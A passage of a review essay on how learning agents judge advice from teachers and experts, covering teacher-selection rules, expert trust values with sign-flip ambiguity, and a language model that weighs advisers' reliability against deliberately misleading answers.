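Mesto and Cruz conclude that agents prefer consistency to high rewards. But the shortest route to the corner is best under all five sets of rewards, so a teacher trained with a reward of 100 has no better route to teach than one trained with 5. The student therefore gave up nothing by choosing the conservative teacher.

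The selection rule is a more likely cause. The student always picks the teacher with the highest total reward so far, which depends on how often the student has used that teacher as well as on how good the advice was. A teacher who earns 1 point per episode has 100 points after 100 episodes, and so beats a teacher who earned 5 points in a single episode. When rewards are negative, the rule instead penalises teachers for being used. Nothing in the rule makes the student try a neglected teacher again, either.

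According to Mesto and Cruz, small step penalties give the conservative teacher an early lead that sustains itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the low-penalty teacher loses even less per step and gains more at the goal. After 100 failed steps, the low-penalty teacher's total would be −1, compared with −5 for the conservative teacher. If the totals instead used the same rewards for every teacher, the penalties in the table could affect them only by changing the quality of the advice.

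The teachers also differed in their starting positions and in how much they explored during training. If the paper lists these settings in the same order as the teachers, the conservative one explored the most and so may have learned more of the grid. Giving all five the same training conditions, or ranking them by average reward, would help separate these explanations.

In a second experiment the goal kept moving, and the student consulted whichever teacher specialised in the current goal. It followed all advice, and inaccurate advice always named the worst action. Learning failed unless advice was available and accurate at least 60 per cent of the time. The accuracy threshold is roughly what one would expect if the worst action usually leads away from the goal. The student would then move a fifth of a cell closer to the goal per step on average at 60 per cent accuracy, but farther away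 at 40 per cent, the next lower level tested. A student that could recognise and reject bad advice might learn from a less accurate teacher.

### Judging teachers before knowing the task

Most of these methods need some independent way to tell good advice from bad. Asmar and Kochenderfer first solve the task without a suggester, then use the resulting Q-values to calculate how likely each type of suggester is to make each suggestion. Their agent already knows how to act once it finds out where the opponent is. Yamagata and colleagues and Erskine and colleagues rely on the task policy, which is poor at first. A robot that is still learning the corridor has neither Q-values from a solved task nor a good policy for judging advice.

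Without such a standard, an agent may mistake consistency for accuracy. Suppose the robot in cell 3 hears "left" ten times and never looks for the station. A careless teacher would rarely repeat the same answer ten times, so the probability that the teacher is careful and the probability that the station is on the left both rise to more than 99 per cent. If the teacher has mixed up left and right, both conclusions are wrong. The calculation, like Advise, assumes that errors are independent.

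Several teachers can check one another, but only up to a point. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study agents that have no reward and learn one from experts who compare pairs of attempts at a task. The agent learns a reward function R and a trust value α for each expert at the same time. It models the probability that an expert prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 as

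1 / (1 + e^(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

The agent trusts an expert whose α is positive, ignores one whose α is near zero, and reverses the answers of one whose α is negative. However, changing the sign of every α and of R leaves all the probabilities the same. The answers therefore fit an honest expert just as well as an expert who always lies about a task with the opposite goal.

The method chooses between these accounts by starting with a reward of zero everywhere and trusting all experts equally, so the majority determines the initial direction. It found the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who always gave the wrong answer, but in none with one reliable expert and three who were always wrong. When the reward started from large random values instead, the method sided with the reliable majority in only 36 per cent of runs. Agreement among teachers is useful evidence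 only if most of them are right, which would not be true of a group that shares a misconception.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, look for evidence of reliability in the learning process. Their agent monitors how steadily its policy and uncertainty change, and learns less from experiences that seem to disrupt them. In their experiments, the agent's trust fell when the rewards were corrupted and recovered afterwards. But a teacher who always makes the same mistake may cause no disruption. The researchers don't claim the method works when the learning process contains no sign that feedback is false.

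A more direct solution is to check some of the advice. If the robot went to look after each of five suggestions and found them all correct, the probability of a careful teacher would rise from 50 to 95 per cent. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, use such checks in a language model that can consult six others. After each verified answer, it updates its estimates of how reliable each adviser is, and how reliable it is itself, on similar questions. It then compares its chance of being right alone, κ, with its expected chance after consulting:

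T·ρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

T is the estimated reliability of the best adviser on this question, κ is the model's accuracy without advice, ρ is its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ is how much bad advice lowers its accuracy. If κ is 0.6, ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, the model consults the adviser when T is at least 0.4. If κ is 0.8 and the other values are unchanged, T has to be at least 0.67.

The model Qwen3-14B alone answered 66.5 per cent of a set of harder questions correctly. When the researchers replaced all the advisers' answers with misleading ones, ordinary consultation lowered this to 50.6 per cent. With the reliability estimates, the model consulted the advisers on only 21 per cent of questions and scored 68.6 per cent. About 170 verified questions were enough for a clear improvement over none.

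To check the teacher's advice, a learning robot may have to act against it. Near a hot bowl, that could cause the accident the teacher was trying to prevent.
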